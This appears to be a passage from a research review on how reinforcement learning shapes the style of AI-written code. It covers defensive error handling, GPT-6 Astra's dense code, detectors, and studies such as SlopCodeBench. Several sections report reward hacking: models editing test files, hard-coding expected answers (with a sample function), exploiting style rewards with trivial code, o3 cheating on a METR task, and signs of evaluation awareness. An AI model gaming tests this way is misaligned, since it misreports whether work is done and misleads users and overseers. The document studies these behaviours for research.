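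Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their reward may discourage different but equivalent solutions. That would limit the model's ability, but it could make its code more human-like by pulling the model back towards the solution a person wrote. The discriminator of Damani and colleagues is less restrictive, because it accepts anything a person might plausibly have written. The main experiments in *SWE-RL* had no tests-only version for comparison and did not measure style, so they show that resemblance to human code can serve as a training signal, but not how much more human the resulting code is.

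### Comments, exceptions and the shape of new code

Edit size is unusually easy to measure, but it applies only when there is code to edit. For new code, the obvious experiment is to compare the programs an open model writes before and after outcome-based training, on tasks that both versions can solve. It would measure the length of the programs, the number of comments and exception handlers, and the shape of the syntax tree (the nested structure that a compiler builds from the text of a program). The main gap in the evidence is that none of the experiments above includes this comparison. If others have published one, it is not well known.

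Researchers who train models to write better code seldom check for side effects. In *Beyond Passing Tests*, Kadam (2026) reviewed 628 studies of ways to improve the quality of model-written code, using a language model to help screen them. Only 70 measured any kind of quality other than the one they were trying to improve. Kadam also found no direct measurement of whether models that reason longer write longer code.

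If a model's programs grew longer during training, the cause could be the training algorithm rather than the reward for passing tests. Kadam cites earlier work showing that GRPO, in its usual form, has a bias that makes responses longer, especially incorrect ones. A good experiment would repeat the comparison with a version of GRPO that removes this bias. It would also use several random seeds, because the sentence experiments of Clark and colleagues showed how far an unrewarded choice can drift by chance.

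The missing experiment should be fairly cheap because suitable models already exist. One pair is Qwen2.5-7B and Code-R1, which Yue and colleagues compared for ability. Ke and colleagues also have models from before and after training. The results would apply only to models much smaller than those in commercial products.

### What style rewards can do, and how models game them

When researchers added a reward for how code is written, the code usually improved in the way they rewarded. Models made smaller edits, their code had fewer detected faults, and people approved of it more. In most cases, the models also passed about as many tests as before, or more. The bulky code in these experiments came from a reward that ignored how code is written, so it is hard to argue that working code must become unreadable as models improve.

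Models also optimise for a style reward. Kadam's review found that when a single automatic score stands for quality, models tend to exploit it. Some reinforcement-learning runs ended with models that wrote trivial code, which can score well because even an empty function has no detected faults. Some automatic fixes satisfied the checker but not human reviewers.

Kadam also compared some of these techniques. The baseline was to sample several programs from an unmodified model and keep the one ranked highest, with the ranking based partly on a checker. With equal computation, the training methods beat this baseline only on the faults that their own checkers counted. Another technique repeatedly sent the faults the checker reported back to the model for correction. This reduced the number of reported faults, but a language model acting as judge rated the resulting code lower for every model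 tested. Such judges have biases, including one towards length, so this doesn't prove that the code was worse. It does show that a fall in a checker's count isn't proof of better code, which is why the human annotators in the study by Robeyns and Aitchison matter so much.

One safeguard is to give credit for style only when the code works. Masud and colleagues recommend this for code generation, and report that one method, Posterior-GRPO, rewards good reasoning only if the program passes. Damani and colleagues tested how much this matters by adding the two parts of their reward instead of multiplying them. This made little difference in bug fixing but a large difference in Countdown-Code, a task in which the model must combine a few numbers to reach a target. The model returns both its solution and the file that tests it, so it can cheat by changing the test file. When the discriminator recognises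 a cheat, adding the parts still gives the model the full reward for passing, while multiplying them removes nearly all of it.

With the multiplied reward, the model's true success rate on Countdown-Code rose from 20% to 60%, and it cheated about 1% of the time. Models rewarded only for passing tests cheated more than 96% of the time after fine-tuning, whatever the strength of the KL penalty. The discriminator worked even though a tenth of its examples, which came from another model, o4-mini, also contained cheating. It needed cheating to be much more common in the model's output than in the examples.

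A discriminator can rely on superficial cues, though. When Damani and colleagues gave theirs the full text of stories, it relied heavily on length, and the model's stories swung between long and short as each network adjusted to the other. Summaries worked better because they hid such cues. In code, a discriminator could rely on the density of comments or the choice of quotation marks. An automatic formatter could make the quotation marks uniform before the program reaches the discriminator, but a developer would have to decide whether comments are a superficial cue or part of what makes code readable.

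## Defensive, test-specific and compressed code from deployed agents

Experiments on small open models can isolate the effect of a reward. But most programmers use commercial agents, whose developers publish little about their rewards, so they have to guess how the agents were trained. Users have complained about unnecessary error handling and about programs that pass the tests without doing the job. Since OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, they have also complained about code so dense that it is hard to read.

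### Defensive code

Andrej Karpathy (2025), an AI researcher who co-founded OpenAI, wrote on X in October that he didn't know what developers were doing to their models during reinforcement learning, but that the models were "mortally terrified of exceptions". An exception is an error that stops a program unless other code catches it. Karpathy considers exceptions a normal part of healthy development. His example was a function that divides one number by another. Replies quoted a message from it, "Division succeeded without known trauma", so the function may well have been a joke, and one reader asked to see the prompt. Nearly 7,000 people liked the post, which suggests that many programmers recognised the habit but doesn't show how common it is.

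Here is `first_repeat` in a defensive style:

```python
def first_repeat(values):
    if not values:
        return None
    try:
        seen = set()
        for value in values:
            if value in seen:
                return value
            seen.add(value)
        return None
    except Exception as error:
        logger.warning("first_repeat failed: %s", error)
        return None
```

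For an empty list, the opening check is redundant, because the loop would do nothing and the function would return `None` anyway. The exception handler does more harm. If the input list contains the list `[1]` twice, the plain version stops with an error, because Python can't put a list in a set. The defensive version logs a warning and wrongly returns `None`, the same value it returns when nothing repeats, so the calling code can't detect the error.

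The forum post *Beware LLMs' pathological guardrailing* describes a more worrying case, in which a function looks up a number in a database and returns 0 if the lookup fails. If the number is a price, a brief connection fault could make an item free. Returning 0 could also hide a misspelt table name until customers ran into the problem.

The usual explanation is that training penalizes a crash much more than an unnecessary check. A crash can lose an attempt its whole reward, while an unnecessary check adds only a few tokens, and many rewards don't penalize tokens at all. Suppose a check takes 20 tokens and each token lowers the reward by 0.0005, as in the invented date-reading example. The check then lowers the reward by 0.01, so it raises the average reward if it rescues more than one attempt in a hundred. Without a token penalty, it raises the average reward if it ever rescues any. As calculated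 earlier, reward differences of this size can change a model's style when the KL penalty is weak.

This explanation fits some error handlers better than others. If a test checks a function's return value, a handler that returns the wrong value earns no reward. A handler helps when it catches a failure in something the tests don't check, such as an optional setting or a log entry, that would otherwise have stopped the rest of the program. Training should therefore encourage handlers most in long programs whose tests check only a few results.

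Defensive code could also have causes other than the reward. A model often can't see what calls its function, and a programmer who didn't know that an earlier step rejects empty lists might sensibly check for them too. Fine-tuning examples could also teach the habit if people or models wrote them to look thorough. The control model that Robeyns and Aitchison trained without a quality reward put handlers around lookups that its own loop had already made safe. That fits the reward explanation, but it is only one example, and there is no sample of the model's code from before training to compare it with.

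Instructions seem to help. *Beware LLMs' pathological guardrailing* recommends telling the agent to fail early and visibly, and to pass errors up to the calling code. A commenter adds that a model often breaks such rules at first but can find and fix the violations when told to review its changes. If so, missing information about the codebase can't fully explain the unnecessary handlers, because the model can identify many of them.

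Some programmers like defensive code. One reply to Karpathy praised Claude Sonnet 4.5's defensive TypeScript, after earlier models had swallowed exceptions. Checks that reject bad input help programmers find faults that handlers would obscure by substituting a default.

### Code that fits the tests

A program can also pass its tests without solving the problem:

```python
def first_repeat(values):
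    if values == [3, 1, 4, 1, 3]:
        return 1
    return None
```

The function passes if the tests contain only this list and an empty one, but it fails for nearly every other list with a repeat. Programmers call this hard-coding. An agent that can write to the test files may change the tests instead. One milder form is a general method with special branches for the tested cases. Lattner suspected something like this in parts of the compiler that Claude wrote.

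Outcome-based training encourages hard-coding only if the model can see the tests or guess what they contain. Ye and colleagues kept their tests outside the model's environment, which removes most of the incentive. Hard-coding also gains little on problems the model can usually solve without it, but GRPO reinforces a hard-coded program especially strongly when it is the only one in its group to pass.

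*EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for this kind of cheating, gives agents contest problems in an environment where they can easily copy expected answers into a program or edit the test file. The researchers looked for cheating with hidden tests, a language model as judge, and a check for changes to the test file. They found explicit cheating by OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. The judge was very good at spotting clear cases. The hidden tests added little, perhaps because honest programs with bugs fail them just as hard-coded programs do. The agents ran on GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which are well behind the current models.

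A small project from late 2025 measured how often a different kind of cheating occurred. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had observed OpenAI's o3 cheating heavily on a task about optimising a model's training. A participant in a one-week project sprint at BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, repeated the test and found cheating in 10 of 10 runs, as judged by a language model. Stating clearly that the model must do the training and must not copy a reference model didn't help. Adding a sentence that threatened disqualification reduced the cheating to 3 of 10 runs.

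The samples are tiny, but chance probably doesn't explain the drop. If the warning had no effect, a split as uneven as 10 and 3 would occur about three times in a thousand. Misunderstanding also looks unlikely, since a clearer rule should then have helped. *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results*, another account of the project, reports signs that o3 was aware of the evaluation, so it might behave differently in ordinary use.

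None of this shows that outcome-based training caused the cheating, because there is no comparison with o3 before that training. The Countdown-Code experiment is better evidence of causation, but its models had first learned from examples that included some cheating, so the reward wasn't the only influence.

### Thirty-five hours on CPython

The complaints about GPT-6 Astra are that its code is too dense, whereas defensive code is longer than it needs to be. The fullest account is Armin Ronacher's September 2026 post *Astra for Coding*. He let the model work unsupervised over a weekend on a new version of Python with virtual threads (lightweight tasks that can run side by side) and lexical scoping (a rule that ties a variable to the block of code where it appears). This meant changing CPython, the standard implementation of Python, which Ronacher knows well because he has worked on it. The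 model chose how to work, kept notes in a folder, and gave jobs to subagents, which are agents that it starts and directs.

Ronacher stopped the run after 35 hours and judged that it had delivered nothing of value. By then the agents had exchanged about 1,400 messages and made 79 commits, which added a net 75,000 lines. They had added more than 2,000 lines an hour, far more than one person could review. The run cost about $1,200 at API prices. The task list began with 1, 2 and 3 and eventually reached labels such as "8b2c2b3".

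Some of the strangest code was temporary. Subagents often edited C files with short Python scripts instead of the harness's patch tool. These scripts read in a whole file, replaced parts of the text and saved it, and they had several statements on a line. In another project, Astra used Bash to start Python, which started Node.js, which started PowerShell. People write messy throwaway commands too, but part of Ronacher's complaint is that he couldn't follow the edits as they happened. More surprisingly, similar code also appeared in the commits.

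This invented test for `first_repeat` imitates the packed style and adds an unexplained number:

```python
def test_first_repeat(self):
    f=first_repeat;self.assertEqual(f([3,1,4,1,3]),1);self.assertIsNone(f([]))
    self.assertEqual(handlers[6]([2,2]),2)
```

An automatic formatter would turn it into this:

```python
def test_first_repeat(self):
    f = first_repeat
    self.assertEqual(f([3, 1, 4, 1, 3]), 1)
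    self.assertIsNone(f([]))
    self.assertEqual(handlers[6]([2, 2]), 2)
```

The layout is now ordinary, but a reader still has to find out what `handlers[6]` is. Ronacher's examples divide in much the same way:

| Found in the committed code | What a formatter can do |
|---|---|
| Tests with statements joined by semicolons and missing spaces | Restore ordinary layout |
| C code with several macro calls on one line, a style that Ronacher says CPython doesn't use | Put each call on its own line |
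| Bare list positions in production code, such as `_task_accelerator[6](task)` | Nothing, because it can't know what position 6 holds |
| A C function that selects operations by number, from 0 to 72 | Nothing, because it can't supply the missing names |
| Production code that came to depend on this function, which began as a test aid | Nothing, because the fault is in the program's structure |

Ronacher found that two of the tests used 10% fewer tokens as written than after formatting. Over the whole run, that saving is negligible. If an average line takes ten tokens, the 75,000 lines contain 750,000 tokens, and a 10% saving is 75,000. Ronacher gives total use as about 1 billion tokens in one part of his post and 4 billion in another. Even on the lower figure, the packed layout would have saved less than one token in 10,000.

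Much of the code he prints is conventional in other ways. The C functions have descriptive names, and several comments explain why a step is necessary. The code also checks whether most memory requests have failed, as CPython programmers do. Ordinary tests seldom trigger such failures, so these checks use tokens but rarely help a program pass. If training had removed every habit that used extra tokens and wasn't required by the tests, it would have removed these checks too. A critic on the Chinese question-and-answer site Zhihu similarly argued that the function names and flow of the published excerpts are understandable, and that the real obstacle to maintenance is hard-coded values that should be parameters.

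*Astra写的代码，人类已经看不懂了* ("Humans can no longer understand the code Astra writes"), a 2026 article from 机器之心 (Synced), collects posts from other users who report problems of both kinds. One user said that Astra saves tokens by leaving out line breaks, which a formatter can put back if the project has one. Others complained of deep nesting, inconsistent errors, and short functions that mix basic utilities with business rules. A formatter would not fix these problems because they are in the program's structure.

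Ronacher's run had no control, because he didn't give the same task to an earlier model under the same conditions. He had tried similar experiments with earlier models, which usually stopped sooner and left behind something digestible. He also chose the excerpts to illustrate his complaint and doesn't estimate how much of the 75,000 lines resembles them. The project was unusual too, since the agents were inventing Python syntax that no human programmer had used. But he says he has since met the same problems in regular programming with Astra, so the unusual project probably isn't the whole explanation.

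### How the style of tool calls might spread

Ronacher suspects that OpenAI trained Astra to spend few tokens on tool calls (the commands an agent runs as it works), which often contain code, and that Astra now uses the same compressed style in code that should stay in the project. He guesses that the reward combines token use, task completion and perhaps some simple measure of complexity, with little weight on whether a person can understand the result. OpenAI has not disclosed the reward, so he can't check this.

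Clark and colleagues' sentence experiments make the idea plausible, because the habit of dropping "that" spread to similar phrases, though rarely to unrelated constructions. A Python script in a tool call is closely related to a Python test in a repository, but the habit would have to spread further to explain the packed C code.

But the leak could also happen while the agent is working, even without a special reward for short tool calls. In some of Ronacher's examples, the new C code and tests sit inside a densely packed Python script that inserts them into a file, so the model may just be continuing the packed style around them. He noticed the problem most when code was "one step removed" from regular code, as with JavaScript inside a web page. He also found Astra's behaviour less bizarre in Pi, another harness, where it mostly used the editing tool. Both observations fit this explanation.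 It could be tested by giving Astra the same tasks with and without permission to edit files through scripts. If the packed code disappeared when the model had to use the editing tool, the harness would be a large part of the cause.

A smaller clue comes from the agents' notes, which ran words and numbers together, as in "all328" and "pass31". The agents later wrote a Python script with a long list of corrections to put the spaces back. According to a comment in the script, this was to keep the evidence readable. So the model could recognise the compressed style as a defect, and repairing it must have used at least some of the tokens the style had saved.

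Limits during use can have a similar effect. According to Synced, Kilo, a company that makes AI coding tools, found that Astra agents left out spaces and articles when it capped the size of messages between them. Kilo concluded that this wasn't a secret code and that people could still read it with some effort. An OpenAI employee advised users to ask Astra for readable messages with normal spacing. These were messages rather than code, but the example suggests that some compression is a response to circumstances and that users can ask for something else.

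A Zhihu user named Kris Tan proposed a more mathematical cause. Some reinforcement learning multiplies a reward by a discount factor slightly below 1 for every step before it arrives, and each token can count as a step. With a factor of 0.9999, a reward of 1 for passing shrinks to about 0.905 after 1,000 tokens and about 0.914 after 900. Shorter code would then get a higher reward even if nobody meant to reward brevity. The math is sound, but the explanation applies only if OpenAI uses such a factor, and basic GRPO doesn't.

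### New projects and absent readers

Synced summarises an explanation from another Astra user, who posts on X as tenobrus. He thinks Astra stops writing for people when it infers that nobody will look at the code, and then solves the immediate problem in as few tokens as possible, in a form that only an AI needs to understand. He calls the result "machineslop" and blames training tasks that test only whether software works. He suggests that OpenAI's previous model, Sol, wrote decent code even when nobody was looking because it had learned no other way to write.

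He also reports that he hasn't seen the problem in existing codebases, but that in new projects Astra strongly tends toward the compressed style, even when he says the project will need long-term maintenance. That fits the case for conventional code, since a new project has no existing style to copy.

The difference between new and old projects doesn't fit tenobrus's explanation well. If Astra packs its code because it expects no human reader, telling it that people will maintain the project should solve much of the problem, but he reports that it doesn't. A simpler explanation would be that Astra has a default style and uses it when it has no example to follow.

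Ronacher's case fits neither account well, since CPython is a large existing codebase with its own conventions. Most of the packed Python he saw was in new tests, but he also found packed statements in the C code and numbered positions in production code. Perhaps the examples in the old files had less influence as the agents filled their context with their own code and notes. tenobrus may also have missed cases, since he is describing his own experience rather than test results.

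Nobody seems to have tested whether Astra writes differently when it has reason to think nobody will read its code. Ronacher says that subagents seemed to behave more strangely when nobody was watching, but he doesn't know whether the model takes this into account. An experiment would need to keep the task, tools and starting files the same and change only one sentence. In half the runs, Astra would be told that a maintainer will review every line, and in the other half, that nobody will read the code.

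*Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) offers some evidence on a related question. It describes an automated auditor that looks for cheating by coding models. Giving the auditor system prompts, tool definitions and codebases from real deployments made its audits harder to tell from real use, raising their realism score from 4.6% to 32.8%, but the rate of cheating didn't change significantly. Seeming to be in a test may therefore affect a model's behaviour less than tenobrus's explanation might suggest. But the study concerned cheating rather than style, and the code a model writes in real use may still have no human reader.

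Not every user of GPT-6 Astra has noticed compressed code. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, John Crepezzi of the trading firm Jane Street says its code needs less iteration to reach production quality. OpenAI chose this testimonial for its launch page, so it is weak evidence about typical users. *It's just a model* (2026), a blog post by a small-business owner, is more independent of OpenAI, though the author discloses an investment in Anthropic. The author agrees with Ronacher that newer models bring disappointing practical gains, but found Astra handled several problems well and doesn't mention dense code. Crepezzi and the blogger may both have worked mainly in existing codebases, where tenobrus hadn't seen compressed code either.

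### GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November 2026. OpenAI claims in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that the model "writes cleaner code" and gets better results on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens. If both claims are true, a model can use fewer tokens without making its code harder to read. It can save far more tokens by avoiding a failed attempt or a needless explanation than by removing spaces. But "cleaner" could refer to layout, program structure or both, and the claim needs an independent check.

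OpenAI's guide to the new model describes a problem in prose similar to the leak that Ronacher suspects in code. According to Search Engine Journal, the guide warns that after a long task the model may carry abbreviations and jargon from its reasoning, or from other agents, into its final answer. It suggests asking for an answer that someone who hasn't followed the work can understand. This supports the idea that private shorthand can spread to text meant for other people, but doesn't show that this happens in code.

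Early reviews don't help much with the question of style. For Tom's Guide's *I tested ChatGPT's new GPT-6.2 Astra with one prompt*, a journalist asked for a family planner to see how close the model could get to a finished website. A finished website can have tidy or nearly unreadable code. Comparing the two versions of Astra would require giving both the same new project, running the same formatter over the results, and having programmers try to change the code without knowing which version wrote it.

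Testing whether the expected reader affects a model's code may also be harder with GPT-6.2 Astra. It shows more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra did, according to the system card quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. A model that recognises the experiment might write for the experimenter, even if told that nobody will look at its code.

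## How model-written and human-written code differ in large samples

Unlike complaints about one agent, large samples of code can show how common a habit is. But researchers usually use them to compare finished models with people, so the results seldom isolate the effect of outcome-based training.

### Names, and a human baseline that moves

In *code_transformed*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of AI influence in code that researchers publish with their papers. They collected 22,074 GitHub repositories linked to arXiv papers from 2020 to 2025, containing about a million Python, C and C++ files. In Python, the share of function names in snake_case (lower-case words joined by underscores, as in `first_repeat`) rose from 40.7% in early 2023 to 49.8% in the third quarter of 2025. Function names also became longer.

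The team tested whether models prefer the same style, using solutions that people had submitted to the contest site Codeforces before 2020. Six models either solved the same problems from scratch or revised the human solutions. The models tended to use more snake_case and longer function names than people did. In a wider test of eleven models, their Python solutions branched more than the human ones, while nearly all their C and C++ solutions branched less. That test included DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek trained from V3, but the team was comparing models with people and didn't set out to measure what that training changed.

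The models' code shared much more wording with human code when they revised a human solution than when they wrote their own. On a scale from 0 to 1, their own Python solutions scored between 0.21 and 0.27 against the human ones, and their revisions scored between 0.50 and 0.85. This fits the argument that existing code keeps new code conventional. The low scores for the models' own solutions don't show that they write strangely, because two people solving a problem separately might share just as little.

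The rise in snake_case makes recent human code a less reliable baseline. If people's habits had stayed as they were in early 2023 and models used snake_case for every function, models would need to have written about 15% of the function names in late 2025 to explain the rise. The real share could be smaller, because people may have copied the style from models, and Xu and colleagues note that some of the trends began before language models were in wide use. Whatever the cause, a study that uses code from 2025 as its human sample may underestimate the gap between human and model code, because that sample has already moved towards the models' style.

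Tamura and Tsugawa (2026), in *Converging Naming Styles, Persistent Network Locality*, found a similar pattern in six languages. They searched commit messages in repositories created in September 2025 for the words ChatGPT, Claude, Codex, Copilot and DeepSeek. The table shows how many function names followed each language's prevailing style.

| Language | Prevailing style | AI tool mentioned | No mention found |
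|---|---|---|---|
| Python | snake_case | 80.2% | 73.2% |
| Rust | snake_case | 77.9% | 66.0% |
| JavaScript | camelCase | 84.0% | 81.0% |
| TypeScript | camelCase | 74.4% | 60.9% |
| Go | camelCase | 93.8% | 88.6% |
| Java | camelCase | 85.6% | 77.8% |

The repositories that mention AI tools follow each language's own convention more closely than the other repositories do, so there is no sign of a single machine style spreading across languages. They also use longer names. Their Python function names average 16.0 characters, compared with 13.7 in the other repositories.

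A mention of an AI tool doesn't prove that a model wrote the code, and many people use these tools without saying so. Only 4% of the Python repositories had a mention, so the second group probably also contains a lot of model-written code, which would make the gaps in the table smaller than the real ones. But developers who mention their tools in commit messages may name things in their code more carefully even without AI, which would widen the gaps. The data also don't show whether the style comes from outcome-based training, because the repositories could contain code from any model.

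Tamura and Tsugawa also compared naming between repositories created in the same quarter. In Python, the average distance between two repositories fell by about 20% between early 2023 and the third quarter of 2025. Naming in the other languages also became more uniform recently, though at different times. A few widely used models could cause this if each has a narrow range of habits. Zhao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning narrowed the range of formats in their small models, but that is weak evidence about code on GitHub, and Tamura and Tsugawa don't claim that AI caused the decline.

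### Code can be too typical

Code can differ from human code by being stranger or by being more ordinary, and predictability distinguishes the two cases. A language model trained on human code gives a probability to each token of a program that wasn't in its training data. The average of the negative base-2 logarithms of these probabilities is the cross-entropy, in bits per token. A cross-entropy of 3 bits is equivalent to the uncertainty of a choice among 8 equally likely tokens, and 4 bits to a choice among 16. This number of choices is called the perplexity. A program with a higher cross-entropy than human code usually has is unusual by human standards, while one with a lower cross-entropy is more typical than most code that people write.

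The largest study to use this measure, *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo, 2026), compares 787,562 human functions in Python, Java and C with model-written versions. The human functions came from over 34,000 GitHub repositories, and three models wrote a version of each from its description. GPT-3.5 wrote Python and Java, gpt-oss wrote C, and DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen2.5-Coder wrote all three languages. Of the four models, only gpt-oss is a reasoning model that its developer is known to have trained heavily with reinforcement learning.

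The team trained a simple statistical model on each author's code, treating all the human programmers as one author. It then tested each statistical model on every author's code and defined the distance between two authors A and B as

distance = ½ × [(H(A→B) − H(A→A)) + (H(B→A) − H(B→B))]

where H(A→B) is the cross-entropy when the model trained on A's code predicts B's. Subtracting H(A→A) removes the difficulty of predicting A's own code.

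A large distance means that human and AI code are easy to tell apart, but not that either is strange. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the statistical model trained on human code scores 4.0 bits on human code and 3.5 on AI code, while the one trained on AI code scores 2.5 on AI code and 5.5 on human code. The distance is ½ × (−0.5 + 3.0), or 1.25 bits, yet both models predict the AI code better than the human code.

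Improta and colleagues found that the AI models' code clustered together and apart from the human code. They describe the models' code as "stylistically templated" and more repetitive, which is closer to the invented example than to alien code. *How do Humans and LLMs Process Confusing Code?* (2025) reports two earlier findings that are consistent with this. Programmers answered questions about code more slowly and less accurately when its perplexity was higher, and perplexity varied less within model-written code than within human code. Together, these findings suggest that model-written code should often be easy to read line by line.

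But these measures cover only short stretches of text, so a project that contains the same function ten times would score as very predictable even though it is badly designed. Results from older models also may not hold for newer ones. The packed lines and unexplained numbers in GPT-6 Astra's code should raise its cross-entropy, which would be easy to check.

### What detectors recognise

A detector that works is evidence that model-written code has regular habits, but not that the habits are strange. A contest held in 2026, SemEval Task 13, tested how well such habits carry over to new settings. *FMI_SU_Yotkova_Kastreva at SemEval-2026 Task 13* (2026) describes the data for the task of telling human from machine code. The 500,000 training samples were short algorithmic programs, most of them in Python, while the test added five more languages and code from research and production software.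 Chauhan and Nur (2026), in *UCSC-NLP at SemEval-2026 Task 13*, built a detector that scored 99.3 out of 100 on samples like those in training and 84.5 on the test. They had trained it partly on programs with the names hidden, to make it rely less on vocabulary. (All the scores here are macro F1, which averages the F1 scores for each class.)

In *AICD Bench*, detectors' scores fell much more steeply in unfamiliar settings, from an average of 63 for familiar languages and kinds of code to 42 for new languages and 20 for new kinds of code. Random guessing would score about 46, so the score of 20 suggests that the detectors had learned cues that are misleading in new kinds of code. Comments are a likely example. People seldom explain their contest solutions, so explanatory comments there suggest that a model wrote the code, but people who write research code often explain a lot.

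Detectors handle code from unfamiliar models better than unfamiliar kinds of code. *AICD Bench* cites results from CodeMirage, an earlier benchmark, in which the best detectors scored over 80 on code from models absent from their training. Identifying an unfamiliar model's family is far harder, with an average score of about 5, against 15 for familiar models. *AICD Bench* includes reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1, but its main results pool them with the rest of their families, so they don't show whether outcome-based training makes code easier to recognise.

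The best detector for model families misclassified 48% of samples from the StarCoder family as human code, compared with 15% for DeepSeek's models and under 1% for OpenAI's. The StarCoder family includes several models that had only pretraining, mostly on human code. This is consistent with pretraining producing human-like code and later stages adding recognisable habits. But OpenAI's samples came from GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, which are not reasoning models. Heavy outcome-based training therefore doesn't seem necessary to make code recognisable, and fine-tuning may be enough.

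In the test of distinguishing human from machine code, some human samples were misclassified by every detector, but no machine sample was. Human code varies more, and the detectors misclassified some of its less common forms as machine-written.

### Single functions and pull requests

The model-written and human-written functions in the study by Improta and colleagues also differ in structure. In all three languages, every model wrote functions with roughly half as many lines and branches as the human ones. Once the team controlled for length, other measures of complexity added little information.

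The models and the human programmers had different information, so pairing each human function with a model's version of the same function doesn't tie any difference to who wrote it, as the team claims it does. The models saw a description that averaged about 25 tokens in Python and Java. The human programmers knew the rest of the project, and may have spent years adding cases that users ran into. A person given only the description might also write a short function. The team later tested a much newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, on 600 of the tasks and found defects in about two thirds of its answers. That figure can't be compared with an ordinary rate for people, because the team had picked tasks that tend to produce defects.

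Pull requests from working projects avoid this problem, because the agent can read the whole codebase. The main collection is AIDev, which according to *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026) has 932,791 pull requests from five coding agents and 6,618 from people. Most studies use a smaller set from popular projects, which has 33,596 agent requests from December 2024 to July 2025, according to *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026). OpenAI's Codex made 21,799 of these, or 65%, while Claude Code made 459. Codex ran on codex-1, which OpenAI trained both to pass tests and to match human style. AIDev is therefore mostly a sample of agents whose developers wanted their code to look normal, so it can't show what rewarding only passing tests would do.

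By simple measures, agents' code changes look much like people's. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) finds only small differences in the number of lines added or changed. The clearest differences are in how agents divide their work into commits and how many files they change. *More Code, Less Reuse* (Huang, Jaisri and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,858 pull requests to Python projects with more than 500 stars. Agents added 23.8 lines on average and people added 23.0, and about 15% of the file changes in each group affected the amount of branching. Mao and colleagues also found small differences, using a closely matched human sample.

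Huang and colleagues found a larger difference in duplication. They measured how similar in meaning each new function in a pull request was to every function already in the project. To do this, they used a model that converts code into lists of numbers, so two functions can match even if they're worded differently. Each pull request's score was its highest match, up to a maximum of 1, excluding functions that had only been moved or renamed. Agents' pull requests averaged 0.287, compared with 0.153 for people's.

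This is good reason to suspect that agents rewrite what they could reuse, but the measurement covers only 617 pull requests to one project, crewAI. Both averages are also very low for a highest-match score, so many requests probably scored zero because they added no functions. If agents add functions more often than people do, their average would be higher even if each new function were just as original. Comparing only the requests that add a function would show whether this explains the difference.

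Reviewers didn't seem to mind. Their comments on agents' pull requests expressed less anger and disgust than those on people's. Huang and colleagues suggest that plausible-looking code may make reviewers less careful. If they are right, review catches problems with names and layout better than it catches a function that duplicates an existing one.

### When agents extend their own code

A single pull request also can't show what happens when an agent has to build on its own earlier design. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) contains 36 programming problems divided into a total of 196 stages. In one problem, the agent builds a tool that searches Python files, then adds support for other languages, then adds searches based on the structure of the code. Each stage starts a new session with only the files from the previous stage and a description of what the program should now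 do. The agent chooses the internal design and can't see the tests. The team tested 15 models, all writing in Python.

The first measure, erosion, is the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most complicated functions. Each function has a mass:

mass = C × √(lines of code)

where C is its cyclomatic complexity, roughly one plus the number of branches and loops. Erosion is the mass of the functions with C above 10, divided by the total mass. Suppose a program has one function with a C of 12 and 49 lines, and three with a C of 4 and 16 lines. Their masses are 84, 16, 16 and 16, so erosion is 84/132, or 0.64. Splitting the big function into two with a C of 7 each would bring it down to zero. The second measure, verbosity, is the share of lines that repeat the structure of other lines or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code.

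The human code comes from 473 open-source Python projects, from hobby projects to major frameworks. "Anti-slop" in the table is a prompt that lists wordy and over-engineered patterns to avoid.

| Code | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|
| Human projects | 0.34 | 0.19 |
| All agents | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| Composer 2 | 0.72 | 0.45 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.76 | 0.48 |
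| GPT-5.2 Codex | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5.5 with anti-slop prompt | 0.21 | 0.21 |

The agents' code was twice as eroded as the human code and 2.3 times as verbose, and only 18 of the 473 human projects were more verbose than the average for agents. As the stages went on, erosion rose in 77% of the agents' runs, and the average number of complicated functions grew from about 4 to 24. In one program by Claude Opus 4.7, the main function grew from 38 lines to 240, partly because the model wrote out the same pair of branches for each of seven options. Most of the growth in verbosity came from duplication, while the rate of wasteful patterns hardly changed.

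The comparison with people is harsher on the agents than it should be. Orlanski and colleagues based their list of wordy patterns partly on code they had seen agents write, so it may miss wordy habits more typical of people. The human projects had maintainers and users, whereas the agents had no reviewers and were told little more than to solve the problem. The finding that agents' code erodes five times as fast per step also isn't a like-for-like comparison, because a step is a commit in the human projects but a whole new feature for the agents, and a commit may be much smaller. The study lacks a baseline of people extending their own programs through the same 36 problems under similar conditions.

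All 15 models are recent enough that outcome-based training probably shaped them, but the benchmark has no version of any model from just before that training. The closest comparison is between Kimi K2.5 and Composer 2, the model that Cursor built from it. Composer 2 passed the core tests at 53% of stages and Kimi K2.5 at 40%, yet the erosion and verbosity of their code are almost identical. So a good deal of extra training made the model more capable without making its code measurably worse. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of rewarding passed tests, because Cursor also made other changes in training, the two models ran in different harnesses, and Kimi K2.5 had already had reinforcement learning.

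The trend across successive models also differs between developers. Erosion and verbosity rose slightly from Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.7 but fell a lot from GPT-5.2 Codex to GPT-5.5. If rewarding results inevitably made code more bloated, OpenAI's models should have become worse too.

The prompt had the largest effect. With the anti-slop prompt, GPT-5.5's code was less eroded than the average human project and nearly as concise, so the model can write better-organised code but doesn't do so by default. But the share of stages at which it passed every test fell from 14.8% to 9.2%. In most cases the code also still got worse from stage to stage, though it started out better. If attempts in training show the same trade-off between organisation and passing tests, a reward for passing tests would favour the messier style.

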